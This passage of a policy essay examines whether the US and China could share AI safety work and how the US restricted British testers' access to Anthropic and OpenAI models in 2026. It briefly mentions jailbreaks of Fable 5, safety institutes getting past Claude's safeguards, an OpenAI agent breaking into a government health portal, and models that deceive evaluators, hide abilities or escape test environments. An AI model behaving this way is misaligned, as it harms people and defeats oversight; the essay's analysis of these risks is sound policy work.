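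Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the idea of a race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that China is not racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. They say most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that its leaders mainly want AI adopted across the economy. In their view, the race to AGI is between American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and that the five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it.

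Public plans are not conclusive, since a government would leave a secret project out of them. Better evidence comes from Transformer, which reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a large state project would require. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still conclude that China does not "yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

American officials and executives have talked about an AI race with China since about 2017. If China still isn't racing, that talk has not yet produced the race critics fear, which makes it harder to argue that such talk is self-fulfilling. An essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) warns that the framing can become self-fulfilling by narrowing political choices. This version of the claim is perhaps easier to defend, because choices can narrow in one country even if the other isn't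 racing.

There is good evidence that this has happened in the United States. Transformer describes a website, bankrolled by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that urged Californians to oppose a bill requiring safety tests because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that OpenAI has used the race to argue against copyright restrictions. According to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), one argument is that Washington leaves competition among American companies unregulated largely because of its competition with China, so that controlling the companies requires a US–China agreement first. (That may overstate the point, as governments can regulate some things without waiting for a rival.)

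The evidence of an effect inside China is weaker. In summer 2025, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House published an action plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark from someone with an interest in changing American policy, but it describes exactly how such an effect would work.

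The companies' financial interest in the race story doesn't make it false. Competition over chips, military AI and markets is real even if China has no project to build AGI, and a Chinese government that has been indifferent to AGI could change its mind after a breakthrough. But Katzke and Futerman's (2024) case against racing, in *The Manhattan Trap*, holds even if the race is real. They argue that the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage makes racing attractive but also makes war more likely. Bauschard fears a Chinese move against Taiwan for much the same reason. Katzke and Futerman also think a race would raise the risk of losing control of the AI.

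### What China says it wants

China's official position is that AI governance should be open to every country. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, excerpted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), China supports discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. It calls for AI systems to be tested and assessed according to their level of risk, for countries to share knowledge about AI, and for developers to make AI technology open source. It also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development.

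Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan calls for global technical standards and for "global solidarity" to realise AI's potential while keeping it safe, reliable, controllable and fair. These texts pair safety with development, so a country that accepts China's case is agreeing to discuss access to technology as well as accidents.

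These terms make sense for a country subject to export controls, and many developing countries share China's interest in access. The offer may still be sincere, but because it serves China's interests, a government can test it by asking for something that doesn't, such as warnings about accidents at Chinese companies. The call for open-source release also raises a safety concern, because once developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), users can remove its refusals and nobody can recall it.

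China also treats AI as a security matter at home. A 2024 Communist Party resolution proposed an "AI security oversight system". Chinese security requirements for generative AI, which Wasil and Durgin quote, tell companies to suspend users who enter "illegal" or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. But the same document also tells companies to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, which suggests that officials who want to control speech can also worry about losing control of AI.

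China also restricts contact. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Security framing would therefore persist in a forum that admits China, because at least two member governments would use it and each would have its own subjects that it refuses to discuss.

### Vague texts, rival platforms and exposed methods

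A forum open to all countries may agree on very little. The United Nations General Assembly's 2024 text on AI, which Wasil and Durgin quote, describes safe AI as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and privacy-preserving, among other things. These terms are too general for an engineer to use in deciding whether to release a model.

Theory gives some support to the pessimists. *A Theory of International Co-operation* models treaties that must be self-enforcing because no world government exists. It finds that such a treaty can hold together about 200 countries only when the gains from cooperating are small, so a global agreement would be least stable where it mattered most. But the number of countries that can cooperate fully ranges from fewer than three to at least 200, depending on the problem. The practical response is to give a wide forum narrow tasks, such as agreeing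 on what counts as a serious AI accident, and to use market access to enforce promises that countries wouldn't otherwise keep.

Another worry is that China would use a forum to promote its own standards. The Wire China notes that the American action plan raises concerns about Chinese companies' influence on international standards relevant to facial recognition and surveillance. Transformer reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has objected to letting "any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Taken literally, his objection would rule out the EU and Britain as well as China. Excluding China also might not help, because it can promote its standards in other bodies, where fewer people may be present to object. A forum on accidents and weapons risks could leave surveillance and censorship off its agenda, although critics could fairly reply that China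 would still gain respectability from its seat.

The danger of exposing sensitive methods is harder to answer. Blomquist and colleagues note that it extends beyond tests, because techniques for reading a model's internal workings can help people build more sophisticated systems as well as supervise existing ones. They suggest that governments share a safety principle without the technical details, or pass findings through a trusted intermediary. With the first approach, a Chinese tester who receives a warning without the method behind it has to trust the warning. An intermediary could repeat the test and vouch for the result, if the US and Chinese governments could agree on one to let into their laboratories.

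## Which safety work rivals could share without strengthening each other

A government that distrusts China can still cooperate with it on some kinds of AI safety work and refuse others. For example, it could agree with Beijing on what counts as a serious AI accident while keeping secret its tests of what AI models know about weapons. Supporters of this approach judge each kind of safety work by what a rival would learn from it.

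Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this view in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They assess the risks of cooperation in four areas but do not compare the benefits, so cooperation in an area they rate as low-risk is not necessarily useful. They count both coordination and collaboration as cooperation. In coordination, governments state a common aim and pursue it separately, as 27 countries and the EU agreed to do in a ministerial statement in Seoul in 2024. In collaboration, which usually exposes more information, they do the work together, as the American and British institutes did when they jointly tested a model.

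### What a rival could gain

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The research may make AI more capable everywhere, which brings dangerous abilities closer even if nobody's lead changes. It may help the rival in particular and shrink the leader's margin. It may reveal secrets that have little to do with AI, since researchers need to know a power grid's weaknesses to estimate what an AI cyber attack could do to it. A partner may also use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will run.

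The table gives their ratings.

| Area of work | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
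| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a definition of an AI incident or a rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They get the lowest risk ratings because they mostly record what every party already knows. Governments could even share standards for protecting model weights, because they can agree on what a good defence must withstand without describing their own defences. They already do this for cryptography. The danger is more political than technical. World Trade Organisation rules favour international standards over domestic ones, and Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese actors have used this as cover for imposing self-serving telecommunications standards on foreign companies in China. The researchers consider such misuse the exception.

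Verification means checking a claim someone has already made, for instance that a training run used no more computing power than its developer declared. The parties can decide in advance what a check will reveal, as the Open Skies Treaty did by limiting surveillance flights to certified sensors with an agreed resolution. Rivals also have a reason to develop the checks together, since neither would trust a device the other had built alone. But an inspector in a data centre may notice how its security works, and a partner could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

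The favourable rating covers research on verification, but governments may still refuse the inspections that the research makes possible. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that China can support shared risk terms, compatible formats for evaluations and exchanges on testing methods. It rules out "intrusive audits" of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters. Many verification methods are also at an early stage. For example, mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification do not yet work well for language models.

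Infrastructure includes the software and computers that safety researchers use. Sharing general testing software, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, probably reveals little. Sharing a computing cluster is riskier because a partner could use it to train dangerous systems, although the other users would have a better chance of noticing this than if the partner worked on its own machines.

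Evaluations are sensitive partly because testers' techniques can also improve a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now put the phrase in the standing instructions of their products. Tests for cyber attack or weapons knowledge also require secret specialist knowledge, but rivals could work together on tests for false or biased content, which don't. They could also study what makes any test unreliable, such as a model having seen the questions in training.

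These ratings come from 22 researchers at Western institutions, and Chinese officials might rate the same work differently. In *超越二元论*, Peking University scholar 祁 (2025) also rejects a simple choice between cooperation and competition. 祁 sorts AI relations by how serious a risk is and how easily people can identify it, and adds that two parties who disagree about the size of a risk will also differ in how willing they are to cooperate on it. A project therefore needs a low rating from both governments.

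### What the nuclear cases show

Rivals have cooperated on strategic technology before, as Bucknall and colleagues describe. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. Russia and the United States shared the cost of the International Space Station, and rival powers are jointly building the ITER fusion reactor. In 2024, the United States and China agreed to act together against money laundering through cryptocurrency.

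The closest parallel to sharing an AI safety method is the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for these locks, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Early locks were simple enough that the United States could explain them without revealing sensitive information about its weapons.

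The United States did not make the same offer to every country. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that earlier contact between experts helped the exchange with the Soviet Union, while a lack of contact impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials withheld nuclear weapon locks from Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons closer to readiness, which could increase the overall risk.

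AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the dangerous technology than those early locks were. A training method that makes a model obey its users also makes the model more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, 苏 and 贾 (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue against simple nuclear analogies because they overlook differences in how the technologies work, and because treating the United States and China as new Cold War rivals leaves out other actors. Private companies build most frontier models, for example, whereas the Soviet government controlled its own warheads.

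American and Chinese nuclear experts have also worked together. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that they began after the political opening of the early 1970s, working on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil safety and security. China was a latecomer in all of these fields and wanted to learn. The United States was far ahead but still wanted to cooperate, so the large gap in knowledge did not prevent the work.

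In 2011 the United States and China agreed to set up a centre near Beijing for training and research on nuclear security, including the protection of nuclear material from theft, and it opened in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, though experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. Preventing nuclear theft looks like one of the safest subjects for rivals to work on together. If competition could derail official work even on that, sorting AI safety work by risk will not be enough to protect it from security framing, though it may still help experts keep talking when officials stop.

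### Dividing a test for dangerous biology

A single test can contain parts that are safe to publish and parts that no government should give a rival. Suppose a safety institute has a 200-question test of whether a model could help an untrained person make a pathogen, and it raises the alarm if a model answers more than 120 questions correctly. The institute could divide the test as follows.

| Part of the test | Close ally | Wide network | Rival |
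|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procedure | In full | General rules only | General rules only |
| Question set | A sample, under secrecy rules | Broad topics only | No |
| Results | In detail, if the developer agrees | Overall findings | A warning about models that anyone can download |

The threshold could be a one-sentence rule that a model matching a trained specialist needs extra safeguards before release. The rule contains no biological information and is more useful if every developer follows it. Someone who has not seen the questions could not interpret the number 120.

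Part of the testing procedure is safe to share. Foreign testers need to know how many attempts a model gets, who marks the answers and whether the developer has switched off the model's refusals, but not all of them need the techniques for extracting its best answers.

The test questions are the most dangerous part to share, because together with their correct answers they are close to a set of instructions. The risk of leaks is also a reason to limit what allies receive. Developers may train on leaked questions, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would then be weak evidence of what a model can do.

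Whether sharing a model's test results would strengthen a rival depends on who has access to the model. If anyone can download it, people in the rival country are exposed to its dangers too, so a warning helps both countries. If a company keeps the model private, the rival could learn from the results how far ahead that company is, or that the model is worth stealing.

A rival might also want its own models tested. Bucknall and colleagues point to early experiments with secure computing environments that keep test data private. One government could load its questions into such an environment and the other its model. Only the score would come out, so neither would have to reveal its questions or model to the other.

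Even a score reveals something. A pass or fail has two possible outcomes, so each run reveals at most one bit of information. A total score has 201 possible values, from 0 to 200, and can reveal up to log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits. A list of right and wrong answers can reveal up to 200 bits. A hostile developer could alter its model slightly, run the test again and keep the changes that raised the score, so the governments would need to limit the number of runs as well as the detail. (The number of bits does not measure danger. A single "fail" could tell a weapons programme which model to use.)

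### A Chinese proposal for shared terms

In late September 2026, the Chinese researcher Liu Chong proposed that China and the United States start by creating a common vocabulary for AI risks. Liu directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to China's Ministry of State Security. His proposal came just after the two countries' presidents had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, 최's report for the South Korean news agency Newspim, cites the South China Morning Post and describes a plan to manage AI risks even if technological competition gets worse.

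Liu says the countries should agree on terms that officials, companies and researchers all understand, but need not adopt the same industrial policy or share core technology or model parameters. He wants common answers to three questions: how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a growing risk means that developers should slow or stop training.

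Liu would not begin with "red lines", fixed limits that no system may cross, because AI changes too quickly for anyone to say where they should be. He prefers responses that become stronger as the risk rises. For example (not one of Liu's), a model that hides its abilities during a test might require only an investigation by its developer, while a model that copies itself to outside computers might require a halt to training and a warning to the other government. RAND, by contrast, lists red lines among the safer subjects to discuss with China. The difference may be small in practice, since an agreed point at which training must stop is itself a kind of red line.

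Most of Liu's plan belongs with protocols, the area that Bucknall and colleagues rate as least risky. But besides a shared vocabulary, he wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of the best American models are closed to outsiders. He also wants mature safety tools to become public goods. Sharing those tools could mean handing over techniques, so a government could accept the shared vocabulary and assess each tool separately.

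The work on terms has some precedent. Since October 2019, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security. Each side has published three reports on AI terminology, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026). These reports show that experts can compare definitions without exchanging anything about how to build a model, though they do not amount to a common glossary.

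The two countries also worry about some of the same behaviour. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to an analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The framework is guidance, not binding law. CISS reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems and for AI to remain under human control. In the United States, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments establish a way to define urgent safety concerns.

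Governments could agree on a list of risks and still disagree about which ones matter most. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritise them differently. Politics widens the gap. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that China's minister of state security named six main AI risks that month, including threats to the country's political regime. CICIR has ties to his ministry, so American negotiators would have reason to ask whether a "security incident" includes political speech.

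A small test by the China Media Project shows how different definitions of safety could affect shared evaluations. It asked Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture, and those from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock replies that named none. Sample questions for Chinese safety tests treat such efforts as "undermining national unity", so a Chinese tester might count the replies as a success where an American tester saw censorship. A narrower list of terms, limited to risks such as escape from a test environment, would avoid much of this problem.

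### How much would leak

RAND is more cautious than Bucknall and colleagues and suggests it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation with China altogether. It gives three examples of how safety work can help a rival. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as the values of freedom and equality. A test of whether a model can carry out cyber attacks can also help train it to do so. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips.

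Sharing safety methods could also create the problem that American officials saw with Pakistan. If a method makes an AI system more reliable, a rival's army may use the system for dangerous tasks it would not have risked before. The system could then cause a crisis despite being somewhat safer than its predecessor. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most such methods themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

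These are good reasons to be careful with particular methods, but whether a method is technical is a poor guide to whether sharing it is risky. For example, counting the chips used in a training run is technical but teaches a rival little about building a better model. RAND concedes that some non-technical advice could also encourage a rival to take more risks. It adds that the United States could learn from China, since all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still considering how to design such a system.

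Both analyses rest on examples and judgement, so we can't tell from them how large the leak would be. Researchers could measure part of it by giving two similar teams the same open model and computing budget, and giving one team a safety method or test as well. Both teams would try to improve the model at a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. If the team with the extra material reached the target in eight weeks and the other took ten, the material would have saved about two weeks.

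Past discoveries would show how long methods stay secret. If rival laboratories usually find a method independently within three months, sharing it saves them about three months at most. It would also help to compare that saving with the roughly six months that, by the Institute for Progress's estimate, Chinese companies already gain from distillation. A safety exchange that saved Chinese developers two weeks would add little to that, but a saving of four months would be significant.

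It would be much harder to learn whether safer systems lead armies to take greater risks. Researchers would need to know which systems an army refused to use before it received the safety method and which it used afterwards, and armies are unlikely to tell them.

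## What close allies have gained and lost

Even a trusted ally can lose access to American AI models. The United Kingdom has exchanged intelligence with the United States since the 1940s, and the two countries' safety institutes have worked together since 2024. But in 2026 the American government twice restricted British access to new models, first by a legal order and then by asking companies to hold models back from British testers. Both restrictions ended within weeks.

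An ally can gain testing access to a model, working access, or both. Testing access lets a safety institute examine what the model can do before release. Working access lets companies, hospitals and agencies use the model, for example to find flaws in their own software before an attacker does.

### The promises of 2024 and 2025

In April 2024 the American and British governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. Their institutes were to develop common testing methods, exchange staff and information about risks, and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. The memorandum only stated intentions, so neither government could enforce it, and it imposed no duties on the companies that own the models.

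In late 2024, the companies let the two institutes jointly test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before their release. The institutes measured what the models could do in biology, cyberattacks and software development. They also tried to get past Claude's built-in safeguards, and usually succeeded.

The o1 results show why a second tester is useful. According to the institutes' joint report, o1 solved 45% of the American institute's cyber challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. On the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, o1 solved 36%, compared with 46% for the best earlier model. A government that saw only one result would have concluded that hacking ability had risen or fallen, depending on which result it saw. By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models, several of them before release, according to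 TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).

The Trump administration then included AI safety in broader technology deals, with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea the following month. Under each deal, the American institute works with its counterpart on standards, ways to measure AI models, and understanding what the most advanced models can do. None of the deals is binding or promises a partner access to an unreleased model. The British deal also covers nuclear power and quantum computing, so an unrelated dispute can hold up the AI safety work. In December 2025, American officials suspended work on the deal because of trade complaints that included food standards and a tax on digital services.

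### Britain's early look at Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. The partners, mostly companies, belong to Project Glasswing and use it to repair their own systems. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

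It published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. The main finding, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, was that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

Britain's testing of the model is the best evidence that close allies gain from the relationship. Britain learned early what the model could do, and its institute published the result, so countries without access learned it too. American officials also got a check on an American company from a testing body larger than their own.

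### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched its next public model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. It is closely related to Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards against misuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

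The order was meant to keep both models from foreigners. Anthropic disabled them for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, according to its later post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The US Commerce Department relaxed the order on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to certain listed organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. All the listed organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The British government therefore still could not use Mythos 5, although British engineers at the listed companies could use it again.

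On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, removed the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day.

### The stated reason and the legal basis

The June order did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of getting the model to ignore its safeguards. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a well-known figure had published one on X on 10 June. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had also raised a jailbreak with senior officials.

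Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws without any trick. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from firms including Nvidia and Adobe, also urged the government to drop the restrictions. They argued that the order made it harder to find and repair software flaws, and that Anthropic's models were only somewhat better than rivals such as Kimi 2.7, a Chinese model that anyone could still use.

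When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that Anthropic had taken steps with the government to address the risks, as Asokan (2026) reports in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. His statement is consistent with a real security concern, but it doesn't show that the concern justified cutting off every foreigner.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a specific company that it needs an export licence for a given item. These letters can take effect at once, without the public consultation that often precedes a new rule. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, this one cited a 2018 law on technologies essential to national security and a regulation on military intelligence.

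The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the military-intelligence regulation is tied to specific countries, including China and Russia. American officials used this rule about rivals' intelligence services to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, including people from the United States' closest intelligence partners. That use had no precedent.

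It isn't clear that the law allows this order. American law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But a customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, and the model stays on the company's computers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and that the department has previously said potential access is not a release. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

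### What prior testing did for Britain

The British institute had tested both models before the order. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to them. Anthropic also listed the institute among the groups that together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch.

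The tests had some practical use. The minister said that the government and the National Cyber Security Centre had advised British companies and regulators on protecting themselves. But one peer claimed that the institute had found ways around the safeguards, including some that could produce instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this. If it is true, the institute had enough access to find a problem but could not delay the release.

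The testing also did not protect British users from losing access to Fable 5. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had his government spend the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Britain received no exemption and regained access on the same day as everybody else.

Other allies drew similar lessons. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of relying on a single supplier's model. In Britain, the Commons science committee later concluded that even allies could cut the country off from critical technology, as MLex reported. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* reports that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign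 control over only about 0.1%.

### Whether the security frame caused the June order

The June case comes close to isolating the effect of security framing, because the models hardly changed while their official description did. Fable 5 was a commercial product on 9 June, a controlled export on 12 June and a product again on 1 July, and foreign access changed each time. The case also meets Floyd's criteria for securitisation, since officials justified the new restriction by the threat they had named. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the American controls on access in the same terms.

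Two things complicate this. News of the jailbreak arrived between the launch and the order, so officials had some new information about the danger. The administration was also already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had publicly celebrated removing it from the Pentagon.

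A grudge can't be the whole explanation, because the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been working with the administration on that release since before Anthropic shut off its models. Even Trump's supporters disagreed about restricting access. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warning that it departed from the president's own strategy for winning the AI race. An allied country's access may therefore depend partly on which side of that argument is ahead in Washington.

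### Models withheld from British testers

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the British institute did not receive the model, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote about this that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its relationships let it test "a range of models". That careful phrase doesn't claim access to every important model.

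(Parliament was itself having trouble getting information. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had heard nothing definite until that week.)

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

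Politico relied on two unnamed sources, that official and one other person. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, so the request itself is fairly well established. It is less certain how many models it affected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had come out two days before the report, but British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

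The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give the institute early access without trouble from the White House (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

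*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the interruption was probably longer. By 11 October, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days, and Narayan did not say whether his testers now had it.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Early access for the British institute |
|---|---|---|
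| Mythos Preview | April | Yes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Yes, before the export order |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | Yes, after the American reversal |

### Security, protectionism or the companies' choice

The official's reason closely matches treating a model as a strategic asset, which its holder uses to repair its own systems first. The danger was real. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Australian officials had disclosed the day before the Politico report that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June.

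Still, it is hard to see how British testing would endanger American systems unless the testers leaked their findings or someone stole them. The official did not mention a leak in the published remarks. The delay also created a security risk, because British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and the British government would learn later what the new models could do to it.

British officials quoted by the Financial Times saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Commercial protectionism explains little here, because the institute doesn't sell anything that competes with OpenAI or Anthropic. Washington may instead want control over who examines American models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports British fears that such reviews would become a purely American matter. An American monopoly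 on reviews would give Washington something to bargain with and make other governments rely on American accounts of what the models can do.

Companies also made choices. The request was not a legal order, and OpenAI gave the institute Astra in the same month that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic said in its announcement, quoted in Greek in Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, that it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. This suggests that Anthropic was not free to decide on its own.

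Other evidence suggests that the choice had limits. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported in July that the companies needed government approval for their lists of partners, though the White House called participation voluntary. After the June order, Anthropic also had good reason to treat an informal request as more than a suggestion.

American government pressure therefore probably explains most of the September restriction, with the companies deciding how strictly to comply. The motive is harder to establish, but a security frame, in which foreigners of any kind add to the risk, fits the pattern better than the alternatives. Rivalry with China doesn't explain why an ally would lose access, and a dislike of regulation doesn't explain why officials would take more control over releases. If the companies had been protecting trade secrets,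 they would have wanted to keep their own government out as well.

A list of dates could help show whether security or bargaining determined when the British institute got access to each model. It would include when the American review began and ended, when officials considered their own systems ready, and when the institute got access. If security was the motive, British access should follow soon after the American work ended, regardless of relations between the two governments. If Washington was using access as leverage, the delay should shrink after lobbying and grow during quarrels.

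The only public evidence of this kind slightly favours leverage as the explanation. According to The Telegraph, the reversal followed lobbying by Narayan. He credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. But the American review may also have finished at about that time, and neither government has published the dates.

### What Britain and Canada can offer each other

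Britain and Canada renewed their own AI security partnership on 13 October, the day after Narayan's announcement. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will develop compatible standards for AI security practices and exchange more information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports where appropriate. Their institutes will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

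The intelligence channels are the most significant part, because they are the practical advantage that supporters of the allies-first view expect from old partners.

The agreement can't replace access to American models, though. Britain has no major frontier developer, and most of the models that worry either government belong to companies in the United States. If those companies withheld a model from both institutes, the institutes would have few findings of their own to share over the secure channel. The announcement also refers only to "exploring" coordinated evaluations, which doesn't commit anyone to carrying one out.

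The partnership may help when only one of the two countries has access to a model. Suppose a developer lets the British institute test a model but has no arrangement with Canada. If the institute found a danger, Britain could warn Canada through the intelligence channel, provided the developer agreed or the institute was willing to risk annoying it.

### Five Eyes advice and Five Eyes access

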